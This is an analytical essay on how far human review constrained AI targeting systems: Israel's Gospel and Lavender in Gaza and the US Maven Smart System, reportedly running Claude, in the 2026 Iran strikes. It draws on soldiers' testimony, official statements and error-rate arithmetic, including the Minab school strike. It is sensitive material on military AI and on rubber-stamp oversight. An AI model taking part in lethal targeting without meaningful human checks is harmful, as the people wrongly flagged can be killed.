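According to the IDF, the tools work only on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, and they produce nothing that an analyst could not otherwise reach. Every phone record and photograph did exist before the program ran, but a program that combines forty harmless-looking records to flag a house as a possible rocket store has made a connection that perhaps nobody had made before. Human Rights Watch says the tools apparently rely on systematic surveillance of all Palestinian residents of Gaza, so the existing intelligence would also cover people whom no analyst had any reason to suspect.

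The IDF's Intelligence Directorate has a standard operating procedure, binding on every intelligence officer, that requires a trained and authorised human analyst to make every identification. The analyst must apply legal definitions, under which a targetable object contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and a targetable person belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. This is stronger than a promise that "a human decides" because it specifies what the human must decide. It also requires a person to judge lawfulness, which no score can determine.

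The IDF adds that a suggestion from the Gospel can never be the sole basis for a target, and that a name in Lavender is never enough to treat someone as a militant the army may attack. For the Gospel, the analyst independently examines the suggestion in light of the sources behind it, and consults further information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could apparently comply by reading only the sources that the program used. That would catch a silly inference, such as treating a phone repair shop as a headquarters because militants' phones keep turning up there, but not an error in the sources themselves. If someone has logged a militant's phone at the wrong address, the program and the analyst will both pick the wrong house.

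An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike it after considering legal, humanitarian, policy and operational advice. IDF procedures require an individual assessment of each strike's expected military advantage and harm to civilians, and do not permit commanders to approve strikes by category.

How much these layers add depends on whether later reviewers can see what earlier ones missed. Suppose the program makes 100 mistaken suggestions, and the analyst, the intelligence officer and the commander's staff each catch half of the mistakes that reach them. Then 50 get past the analyst, 25 past the officer and 12 or 13 past the staff. But if the officer and the staff work from the analyst's summary and cannot spot what the analyst missed, all 50 are approved at every stage. The IDF says that the professionals at the later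 stages receive "intelligence and other information regarding the target", which could mean the intercepted calls themselves or a single page about them.

### How officers described the work earlier

Before the press reports of 2023 and 2024, Israeli officers spoke of this software with some pride and mostly discussed its output. The chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that artificial intelligence let the Intelligence Directorate generate as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, according to JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'* (2022).

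In February 2023 a Colonel Yoav, who headed data science and AI in the signals intelligence Unit 8200, gave a talk at Tel Aviv University about the Gaza war of May 2021. In the Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, he says his unit started from "original subgroups", worked out their circle of personal connections and calculated relevant features. It would then "rank results and determine thresholds" and use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. In Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he describes a system that could "locate dangerous people" when given a list of people the army had already incriminated. He said the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks.

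This sounds much like the scoring that produced Christo's seven, with the list of incriminated people as the ground truth. Yoav said that the new methods helped produce 200 new targets in ten days, and that his unit updated its systems 150 times in the same period, an average of 15 times a day. Some updates may have been repairs unrelated to the ranking, but if many changed the ranking, an analyst who tested the system at the start of the week would have learned little about the version in use at the end.

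Yoav also talked of "breaking the human barrier", by which he seems to have meant the months people had needed to find targets without such methods. He treated people as the slow part of the process, whereas the IDF's later documents present them as the safeguard. Both can be true if the machine speeds up the search for targets without changing how people check them, but then the hours spent checking have to grow as fast as the list of targets.

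The official line in the first weeks of the 2023 war combined the two accounts. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) summarises a post of 2 November in which the IDF said its Directorate of Targets was using the Gospel to produce targets rapidly. The system gave a recommendation to a human analyst, who decided whether to pass it on. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the stated goal was a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's identification. At about the same time the IDF said that AI and automated tools helped it to "produce reliable targets quickly and accurately", as quoted by The Times of Israel, and that hundreds of soldiers were working to produce new targets "on a large scale".

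### Do the accounts conflict?

The army's statements about producing targets are consistent with its claim that the systems are only tools. Its November 2023 post already said that an analyst made the decision, and the later page denies only that the programs generate targets "on their own". The army stressed speed when it was advertising its capacity, then shifted its emphasis to the people involved once it had to answer accusations. It still stresses both. In 2026 Israeli officials told ynet, in *Shaping the new battlefield*, that operations on the scale of the strikes in Iran and Lebanon would be impossible without human-machine integration.

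The phrase "complete match" is harder to reconcile with the claim that the system is only a tool. If the match were complete, analysts would never disagree with the Gospel, and their review would change nothing. Developers often test a program against experts, so on a charitable reading the phrase only means that the Gospel should become as good as a careful analyst. But a rising rate of agreement could mean either that the program had improved or that analysts had started to defer to it, and no one could tell which from the figures alone. The army could find out by having some analysts judge a case before they see the recommendation, but it has not said whether it does this.

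In its April 2024 reply, the IDF states that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or one that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is very hard to reconcile with Yoav's talk. In the IDF's defence, the press reports of the talk do not name Lavender, and the army may have retired Yoav's system before 2024. The IDF may also be relying on a narrow meaning of "identifies", since under the standard operating procedure only an analyst can identify a target, whatever a program has calculated. But that would not justify the denial of prediction, because ranking people by how closely they resemble known militants and then setting a cutoff is prediction in the ordinary statistical sense. Unless the IDF had stopped doing what Yoav described, its denial was misleading.

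The IDF does not repeat that denial in the current version of its page. It rejects the narrower claim that AI selects targets "autonomously" or "independently". That would still allow a program to rank every adult in Gaza and pass the top names to an analyst. The narrower denial also doesn't address the main accusation, because the soldiers in the press reports described people approving each name in about 20 seconds, not a machine acting alone.

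### Defenders outside the army

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), the Israeli legal scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan argue that critics have mistaken the first step for the whole procedure. Mimran has served as a reservist legal adviser to the head of the IDF's Southern Command, which is responsible for the war in Gaza, so he knows the procedure from inside and has ties to the people he is defending. The two scholars call the process in the +972 report "a very preliminary one" and say that the analyst's suggestion must still pass the lawyers and senior officers of the target room, who sometimes reject it. If they are right, a name received more scrutiny than the 20 seconds an analyst spent on it, which is a good reply to anyone who treats the press reports as an account of the entire process.

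They also report the IDF's assurance that the Gospel gives the analyst accessible, understandable information about the basis of each recommendation. If the information accurately reflected that basis and the analyst had time to read it, the analyst could tell a case like Ana's from one like Ben's, which would answer part of Amoore's objection.

Writing with Magda Pacholska and Lena Trabucco in *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), for the military law blog Articles of War, the same scholars classify the Gospel as "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system" because commanders may disregard it. They still consider it a new "means of warfare" that Israel should submit to legal review, and they concede that automation bias is hard to avoid in heavy fighting. IEMed (2025), a less sympathetic Mediterranean policy institute, also classifies the IDF's targeting programs as decision-support systems.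 RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that even if the programs merely manage information, as the IDF maintains, the analysts would still need to understand how they work.

Mimran and Dahan's defence is weakest on speed. They acknowledge that producing targets rapidly, with little time for review, may fall short of the duty to take precautions, but reply that "the formal IDF's stance on this matter seems to address this concern". A formal stance can't do that, because the concern is whether people under pressure follow the rules. At the end of the article, they urge that separate approval and target-room review should happen "always" and "without exceptions", which suggests that they too see a risk that an army might skip these steps. Mimran (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, restates the case and adds that IDF commanders take the underlying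 sensor data, image timestamps and intercepts as a starting point. If they do so for every target, my worry about summaries would largely disappear, but he gives no evidence of how often they do.

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, proposes in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the IDF correctly describes what it designed the programs to do, while the soldiers describe how their colleagues used them in the first weeks of the war. This is plausible and doesn't require anybody to be lying. It would mean that the IDF's documents are accurate about the rules but give the public little information about those weeks.

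Elliott also doubts that identification and attack are as separate as the IDF says. Mimran and Dahan mention another program, Fire Factory, which calculates ammunition, proposes timelines and allocates targets. They describe it as an "amalgamate" of two phases of targeting, developing the target and choosing the means to strike it. This worries Elliott, who thinks the people who choose the bombs should not also decide who is a target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that intelligence and operations staff work side by side for good reason, and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. His point about staff work is reasonable, and a commander can still make a separate decision afterwards. But the IDF's page covers only the Gospel and Lavender, so readers can't use it to judge how Fire Factory affects that separation.

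### What the word "tool" leaves out

By calling its programs tools, the IDF denies that they act alone. It also concedes that the software helps to determine where analysts look and that people answer for the result, so it cannot easily blame the software later for a wrongful strike. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, nevertheless regards the human in the loop as an alibi for killing on a large scale.

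But some tools steer their users more than others. Someone with a metal detector makes every decision to dig, though they dig almost only where it beeps. The Gospel, as the IDF itself describes it, works similarly. Even a perfectly conscientious analyst reviews only the cases that come up, and the program influences which cases those are.

A targeting system also influences how many targets there are. Suppose that one approved target in 50 is a mistake. An army that approves 100 targets a year makes two mistakes. If it approves 1,200, the increase that Kochavi's comparison implies, it makes 24, even if it takes just as much care at every stage. To keep the number at two, it would have to cut its error rate to a twelfth of what it was. The IDF told the New York Times that the laws of armed conflict set no limit on the number or pace of lawful strikes. That is a fair answer to the claim that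 a high total proves a crime, but mistaken identifications still rise with the total.

The IDF says that its tools reduce the risk of error, and that they cannot be the sole basis for a target "regardless of how accurate they are". It gives no error rate and doesn't mention thresholds, though Yoav did in 2023. IEMed lists a high tolerance for model error and a low threshold for identifying targets among the concerns people have raised. Some of this information is reasonable to withhold, because militants who knew what raised a score could change their habits to stay below the threshold. An overall error rate, or the share of suggestions that analysts reject, would reveal much less. In December 2023 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) filed a freedom of information request about the Gospel. The IDF replied in a letter, which Mimran cites, that its procedures ensure meaningful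 human involvement.

Articles of War's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* also noted that the IDF had not disclosed how long it took to review a target, and the current version of the IDF's page still gives no figure. Elliott made an estimate from the air force's announcements, which reported strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the campaign, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time, which would leave each of them about 17 minutes per target. The estimate is rough, since Elliott accepts that the army had probably validated some of the targets before the war, and Cox points out that not every file needs a lawyer. It also doesn't cover the analysts' review time, and the only public accounts of how long they spent on a name come from soldiers who talked to journalists.

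## What did the human check in Gaza reportedly consist of?

The fullest of those soldiers' accounts appear in two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published jointly. One, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence and deals mainly with the Gospel, the program that suggests buildings as targets. One former officer said that a person looked over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

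*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024, covers the program that scores people. Its sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. The Guardian published the same officers' testimony, so its report is not independent confirmation. Some of the best-known claims rest on fewer than six sources. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000 Palestinians marked as suspected militants, and one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B, gave the 20-second figure.

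### A man's voice on the phone

In Israel's earlier wars in Gaza, a "human target" was a senior commander. Before the army could bomb him at home, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank, find his address and phone number, and find out when he was home. According to Abraham's sources, the army decided after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands. Lavender made this possible by giving almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.

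About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had picked, and judged that it had identified about 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen somebody. For suspected junior militants, the sources said, the only remaining check on the person was whether the target was a man. The army assumed that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

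B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Human involvement in a strike went beyond those 20 seconds, because permission to bomb also depended on an assessment of the likely harm to civilians. But the sources said that no later step would have caught a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

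The check was also poorly suited to catching Lavender's errors. Listening for a male voice could rule out a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind, in which a militant passed his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and the army bombed that man in his house with his family. The program also picked out militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, and people who happened to share an operative's name and nickname.

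Some of the officers defended relying on the machine. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October. Another officer thought a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower, and that in war you have to accept the margin of error. B.'s argument deserves some weight, since grieving analysts working without software could also make terrible mistakes. But he was comparing the machine's error rate with that of soldiers, and the officers gave a figure only for the machine.

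The army seems to have had time to spend much more than 20 seconds on each name, though not enough to investigate everyone thoroughly in the first weeks. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, puts the staff of the army's "target factory" early in the war at about 300 soldiers, working around the clock. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours in total, or 41 minutes per soldier. At three minutes a name, each soldier would have needed a little over six hours, and at five hours a name, 77 eight-hour shifts. These estimates are rough, because the soldiers also had to vet buildings and no source reports that all 37,000 names reached a reviewer.

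### How good was the list?

The often-repeated 10 per cent error rate is shaky because Abraham describes the test behind it in two different ways. He writes that staff checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, and elsewhere that the 10 per cent counted as errors were not members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer on its payroll was affiliated with it without being a fighter. If staff counted him as a correct result, more than 10 per cent of the people on the list were not fighters.

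Human Rights Watch studied the 2023 talk by Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 and believes that the tool he described was either Lavender or something that relies on the same technology. The tool used "positive unlabelled learning", in which developers label only the people whom the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group, leave everyone else unlabelled, and have the algorithm search for others who share the suspects' characteristics.

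Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, suggested some of these characteristics in a 2021 book, including belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The Post's sources said that Lavender used the same ones. Changing addresses often may be a useful clue in peacetime, but it would have applied to many more people after Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave their homes in October 2023. Changing phones would also have been a weaker clue, since one of Abraham's sources remarked that Palestinians do so all the time in war.

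Human Rights Watch concludes that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too harsh on a recognised technique, because people can check a sample of the results by hand and measure how well it works. But the training data include nobody whom the army has confirmed to be a civilian, so developers cannot use the data directly to measure how often the program wrongly flags civilians. Any estimate of that error rate therefore depends heavily on those few hundred names. RUSI has also seen no sign of a process for correcting the model while it is in use.

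There is also reason to doubt that the 10 per cent error rate applied to the list at its longest, when it held 37,000 names. In November 2023 +972 Magazine reported that Israel estimated Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. If 90 per cent of the names were right, the list contained 33,300 genuine militants, more than the entire estimate. Lavender was also meant to mark Islamic Jihad's fighters, who could make up the difference, but only if the program had missed hardly anybody. It seems more likely that the list at its longest contained a larger share of mistakes than the sample did.

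### When the targets ran out

B. said the list grew so long because, on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and his superiors shouted at the officers to bring them more. He said the system's list peaked at 37,000, but the number kept changing depending on where people set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When they set it low, the list included civil defence workers and police officers, on whom he said it would be a shame to waste bombs.

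Other sources also described pressure to produce targets. One source in the army's targets division told +972 Magazine that the staff worked from a checklist and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Eleven of them said that the air force used up much of its pre-war bank of vetted targets within days, and five officers said that many people were then encouraged to propose a certain number of new ones each day. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. In the 2021 war it had attacked about 136 a day, and intelligence sources said that even at rates like that the air force had run out of targets of military value.

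Lowering the threshold makes a list longer and less accurate, as in the invented town of 10,000 adults. To see how inaccurate the added names can be, suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 24,000 (80% of 30,000) | 27,000 (90% of 30,000) |
| Others flagged | 9,700 (1% of 970,000) | 29,100 (3% of 970,000) |
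| Names on the list | 33,700 | 56,100 |
| Share of names that are wrong | 29% | 52% |
| Review time at 20 seconds a name | 187 hours | 312 hours |

Civilians so outnumber fighters that wrongly flagging 1 per cent of them makes nearly three in ten names on the first list wrong. The lower threshold adds 22,400 people, of whom 19,400, or 87 per cent, are not fighters. An officer who had learned to trust the first list, and who gave each new name the same 20 seconds, would be approving mostly civilians.

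Checking that each target is male cannot fix this, because a civilian man passes the check as easily as a fighter does. Suppose half of the people wrongly flagged at the lower threshold are women, and the reviewer catches every one of them. That leaves 14,550 civilian men on a list of 41,550, so 35 per cent of the names are still wrong. A program trained on the records of male fighters would probably flag far more men than women by mistake, in which case the check would remove even fewer errors.

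The army assumed that every woman on the list was an error. If the share of women had jumped after somebody lowered the threshold, that would have been a sign that the program was probably flagging more civilian men too. The officers did not say whether anyone counted the women.

### "Where's Daddy?"

After approving a name, the army still had to find the man. Abraham's sources described several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", that tracked thousands of listed people at once and alerted an officer when one of them went home, so that the officer could mark the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but not how it works.

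One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 new targets to the tracking systems on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. Looking back, he thought this had been a serious decision, and he said such decisions were not made at high levels.

An alert from a phone shows at best that the phone is near the house. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place, and the person may leave before the bomb arrives. In the later part of Abraham's report, which Green Social Thought reposted, an officer recalls a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside. Kingsley reports a similar strike in November 2023 on a money changer with links to Islamic Jihad. No one had checked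 where he was for seven hours. He survived, and the strike killed two women.

An assessment of harm to civilians was supposed to follow B.'s 20 seconds, but it often relied on a formula as well. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. If half had left a neighbourhood, officers assumed that a house with ten pre-war residents now held five. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that intelligence officers routinely used this model, which did not account for dead batteries, network failures or displaced families crowding in together. Some officers checked much more thoroughly, for example by hacking a target's phone to hear who was with him, but they often lacked the time to do so for low-ranking militants.

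Later reporting strengthened Abraham's account of how many civilian deaths the army would accept. His sources had described a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Eight months later, Kingsley reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 had authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The IDF maintains that it weighs every strike individually, but it acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed. The officers who spoke to Abraham were right about the limit, which makes the rest of their account somewhat more credible.

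### The denial, and what later reporting changed

The IDF told Abraham that its programs were "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst had to examine every target independently. It takes the same position on a page it updated in October 2026. Two American newspapers reported on the human checks in the last week of December 2024, and both found that they varied more than either Abraham or the army had described.

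According to the Post's report in the NZ Herald, many analysts had to vet the Gospel's and Lavender's recommendations, which took from three minutes to five hours. A rule had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but two people said the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male. This person accepted that an army at war might halve the intelligence work, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

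Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Post's investigation for their view that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". The remark is in a footnote to an experiment with West Point cadets, and they say the controversy is beyond the paper's scope. They are right that 20 seconds was not standard for every unit throughout the war, but the Post's article does not refute B. It independently reports the male-only check, and also attacks with no check, which is worse than anything he described.

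Kahn and colleagues add that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Abraham's sources likewise said that the army measured the program's accuracy, decided that an error rate of 10 per cent was tolerable, and moved the threshold when it wanted more names. The people who made those decisions can be asked to defend them. But the decisions covered thousands of people at a time, so they do not show that anyone examined the evidence against a particular man.

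The Times investigation best explains why the accounts differ. At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of verification varied by unit. Some said they confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his involvement in Hamas's military wing, which is a far better check than listening for a male voice. Three officers said that in other units a man counted as confirmed as long as Lavender listed him.

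The IDF denied that this was ever its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The denial may well be true even if it happened, because units can break a policy. But superiors could overrule such an analyst only if they knew what the analyst had relied on. Former senior officials told the Post that the reports reaching senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew. An analyst's immediate superior may have known more.

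*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that a reviewer could see a person's profile, which listed the time of each intercepted call and the names and numbers of the people on it. The reviewer had to take an extra step to hear the original audio or see a translated transcript. The Israeli military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation into Hebrew. The army told the AP that its tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy".

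All sides agree that Lavender and the Gospel helped analysts find targets, that people approved them, and that the pace was far higher than in earlier wars. A RUSI commentary adds that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds a day, and that commanders strike with "near-comprehensive knowledge" of conditions at the target. It argues that people, not an algorithm, knowingly chose these strikes. It may be right about who chose them, but near-comprehensive knowledge is hard to reconcile with locations that were seven hours old and head counts based on phone signals from the surrounding blocks.

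The main factual dispute is whether being listed in Lavender was ever enough to make someone a target. There is now fairly strong evidence that it sometimes was, at least in some units early in the war, but much weaker evidence that this was the army's general practice. Abraham, the Post and the Times all found people who said a listing had been enough, though their anonymous sources may overlap and nobody outside the army can inspect the files.

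It is also unclear how long it lasted. Abraham's sources date the approval to adopt Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. Another of his sources, an officer called E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions. Another source said that everyone marked by Lavender went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Different units may have done different things. If E. is right, however, the army relaxed its checks just as the strikes they applied to were ending, and many fewer people died after a 20-second review than the figure of 37,000 might suggest.

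No public source gives figures for how many strikes followed a male-only check, or how many of the men who passed it were civilians. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools. In the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, which carries the AP's findings, sources say it is extremely hard to tell when AI contributed to an error, because the army combines it with so many other kinds of intelligence. The army may not know either. After earlier strikes on people, its intelligence staff routinely worked out whether the target was dead and who had died with him. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this step for the junior militants its software had marked, to save time.

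## How did the United States describe the human role in its 2026 strikes on Iran?

American commanders said that in their strikes on Iran, software sorted the information and people decided what to hit, much as the IDF had said of its work in Gaza. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026, and the Americans called their part of it Operation Epic Fury. That morning, an American missile hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many people immediately suspected AI. The findings so far point mainly to old data and to people who failed to check it, which is a problem for the argument that human review is the safeguard.

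### What the Maven Smart System does

The main software in the campaign grew out of Project Maven, a drone-video programme that Google employees had protested against. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. The American data-analysis company Palantir builds the current version, the Maven Smart System. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands.

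Maven brings satellite images, radar and intelligence reports together in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff work out how to hit them, including the fuel and munitions needed. Maven is a decision-support system because a person still has to approve the strike.

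Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. Albergotti writes that Claude quickly scanned and summarised relevant documents. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven, running Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Reporters may have attributed the whole system's output to its best-known part. Even if Claude only summarised documents, its role could matter, because a summary might leave out a sentence that would have made a reviewer stop.

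An earlier case shows how a person's decision to attack can depend on what Maven detects. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

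Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. The rise in deaths in his headline doesn't show that Maven caused them, since heavier fighting would also raise the number. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has probably improved a good deal since then.

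### A thousand targets in a day

The military is interested in Maven in large part because it reduces the number of staff needed for targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Probasco of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The comparison does not show how many of the people no longer needed had been catching mistakes.

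*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, including the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and 13,000 within a month. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds on the first day. The average over the month was about 430 a day, almost exactly the IDF's rate in the first 35 days in Gaza. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts American strikes alone at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them.

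Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed on American television in October that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The same planning once took 50 people two weeks, he said. If those 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they spent 4,000 hours in total, or four hours on each strike. One person working for four hours has about 14 seconds for each strike, less than the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer B. said he spent on a name.

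But the comparison with B. is not quite fair. Sankar sells the software and has reason to make it sound fast. He was also talking about planning strikes, whereas B. was supposed to be checking whether a man was a militant. Albergotti's sources say the United States has compiled its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Someone may therefore have spent weeks studying a missile factory, years before a planner took seconds to schedule the strike on it. Khamenei surely also received more attention than the average target.

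A target list prepared long in advance can become outdated as buildings change, and it can run out. By July the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to the sources of an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Albergotti says the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, so the software presumably mattered more as the list ran out. Officers in Gaza described lowering the threshold when they ran short of targets. It is not publicly known whether Central Command relaxed any of its standards.

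### What officials said about the human role

Cooper, whose command ran the campaign, made the best-known statement in March. According to DefenseScoop, he said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot, and when. He then said that AI tools could "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". According to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026), he told a Pentagon briefing on 16 April that "Humans are always in the loop in this process".

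Other commanders distinguished "AI supporting the kill chain" from "AI controlling the kill chain", as Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* put it. Sankar likewise said that people imagine "AI picking the targets" and that this was not happening. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Sankar's statement is compatible with theirs only if "picking" means making the final choice, and a listener could easily think he was denying much more.

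Cooper's statements are probably true, and critics of the campaign mostly accept that people approved the strikes. But he was describing a practice that his successors could change without violating the Pentagon's weapons directive, which does not require a person to approve each target.

Cooper promised only that a human would make the final decision, whereas the IDF says that a trained analyst must also identify every target before a commander decides whether to strike it.

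Cooper's view is reasonable. An officer who no longer has to spend a day collating reports could spend it examining the target, and might well make a better decision. That depends on what the military does with the time it saves. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each one. He gave no figure, and settling the matter would require Central Command's actual review times. But if Maven halves the work on each target and the number of targets doubles, the total work stays the same and officers gain no time to examine targets.

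### The school in Minab

The missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at about 10:45 a.m. local time. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Early figures were higher, including one of 175 or more in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on 11 March.

The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that at some point between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three entrances for the public. Somebody also marked out a playing field on the tarmac and painted the walls pink and blue. The school had had an online presence for years, and by February 2026 anyone could have seen from public satellite images that it was civilian.

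The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the armed forces with military intelligence, still labelled the building as part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found that officers at Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. The investigation concluded that the United States was responsible, after President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. According to Just Security, the officers reportedly did not check the data against current images or intelligence.

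An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the Minab school strike, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. The analyst's note never reached the people who needed it, partly because the military's systems did not share information. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

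Human reviewers should have had further chances to catch the error. The military experts Albergotti interviewed said reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can request a computer-vision check, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested one in this case, but a reviewer who saw only a file labelled "military" and a recent photograph of some buildings would have had little reason to.

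The same experts said that the school would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. The lawyers could therefore have done their review correctly and still missed the error, because they would have been assessing a strike on a base. Another officer approving the same file would not have caught it either, but a person or program with newer information, such as a current map or the results of an internet search, could have.

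Amoore argues that doubts disappear before any responsible person sees the output. At Minab, an analyst had a doubt, but an ordinary database entry, without any machine learning, seems to have hidden it by the time the building became a set of coordinates. This supports her view that review at the end comes too late to recover what earlier steps discarded, but it weakens any suggestion that algorithms are the special cause. Somebody could have recovered the doubt by asking the right person, as with the engineers before the *Challenger* launch.

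### Whether AI had any part

People suspected AI partly because of the timing. Lawfare notes that the Minab strike came days after a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which led people to speculate about Claude. American forces have killed civilians by mistake before, including ten people, seven of them children, in a drone strike in Afghanistan in August 2021.

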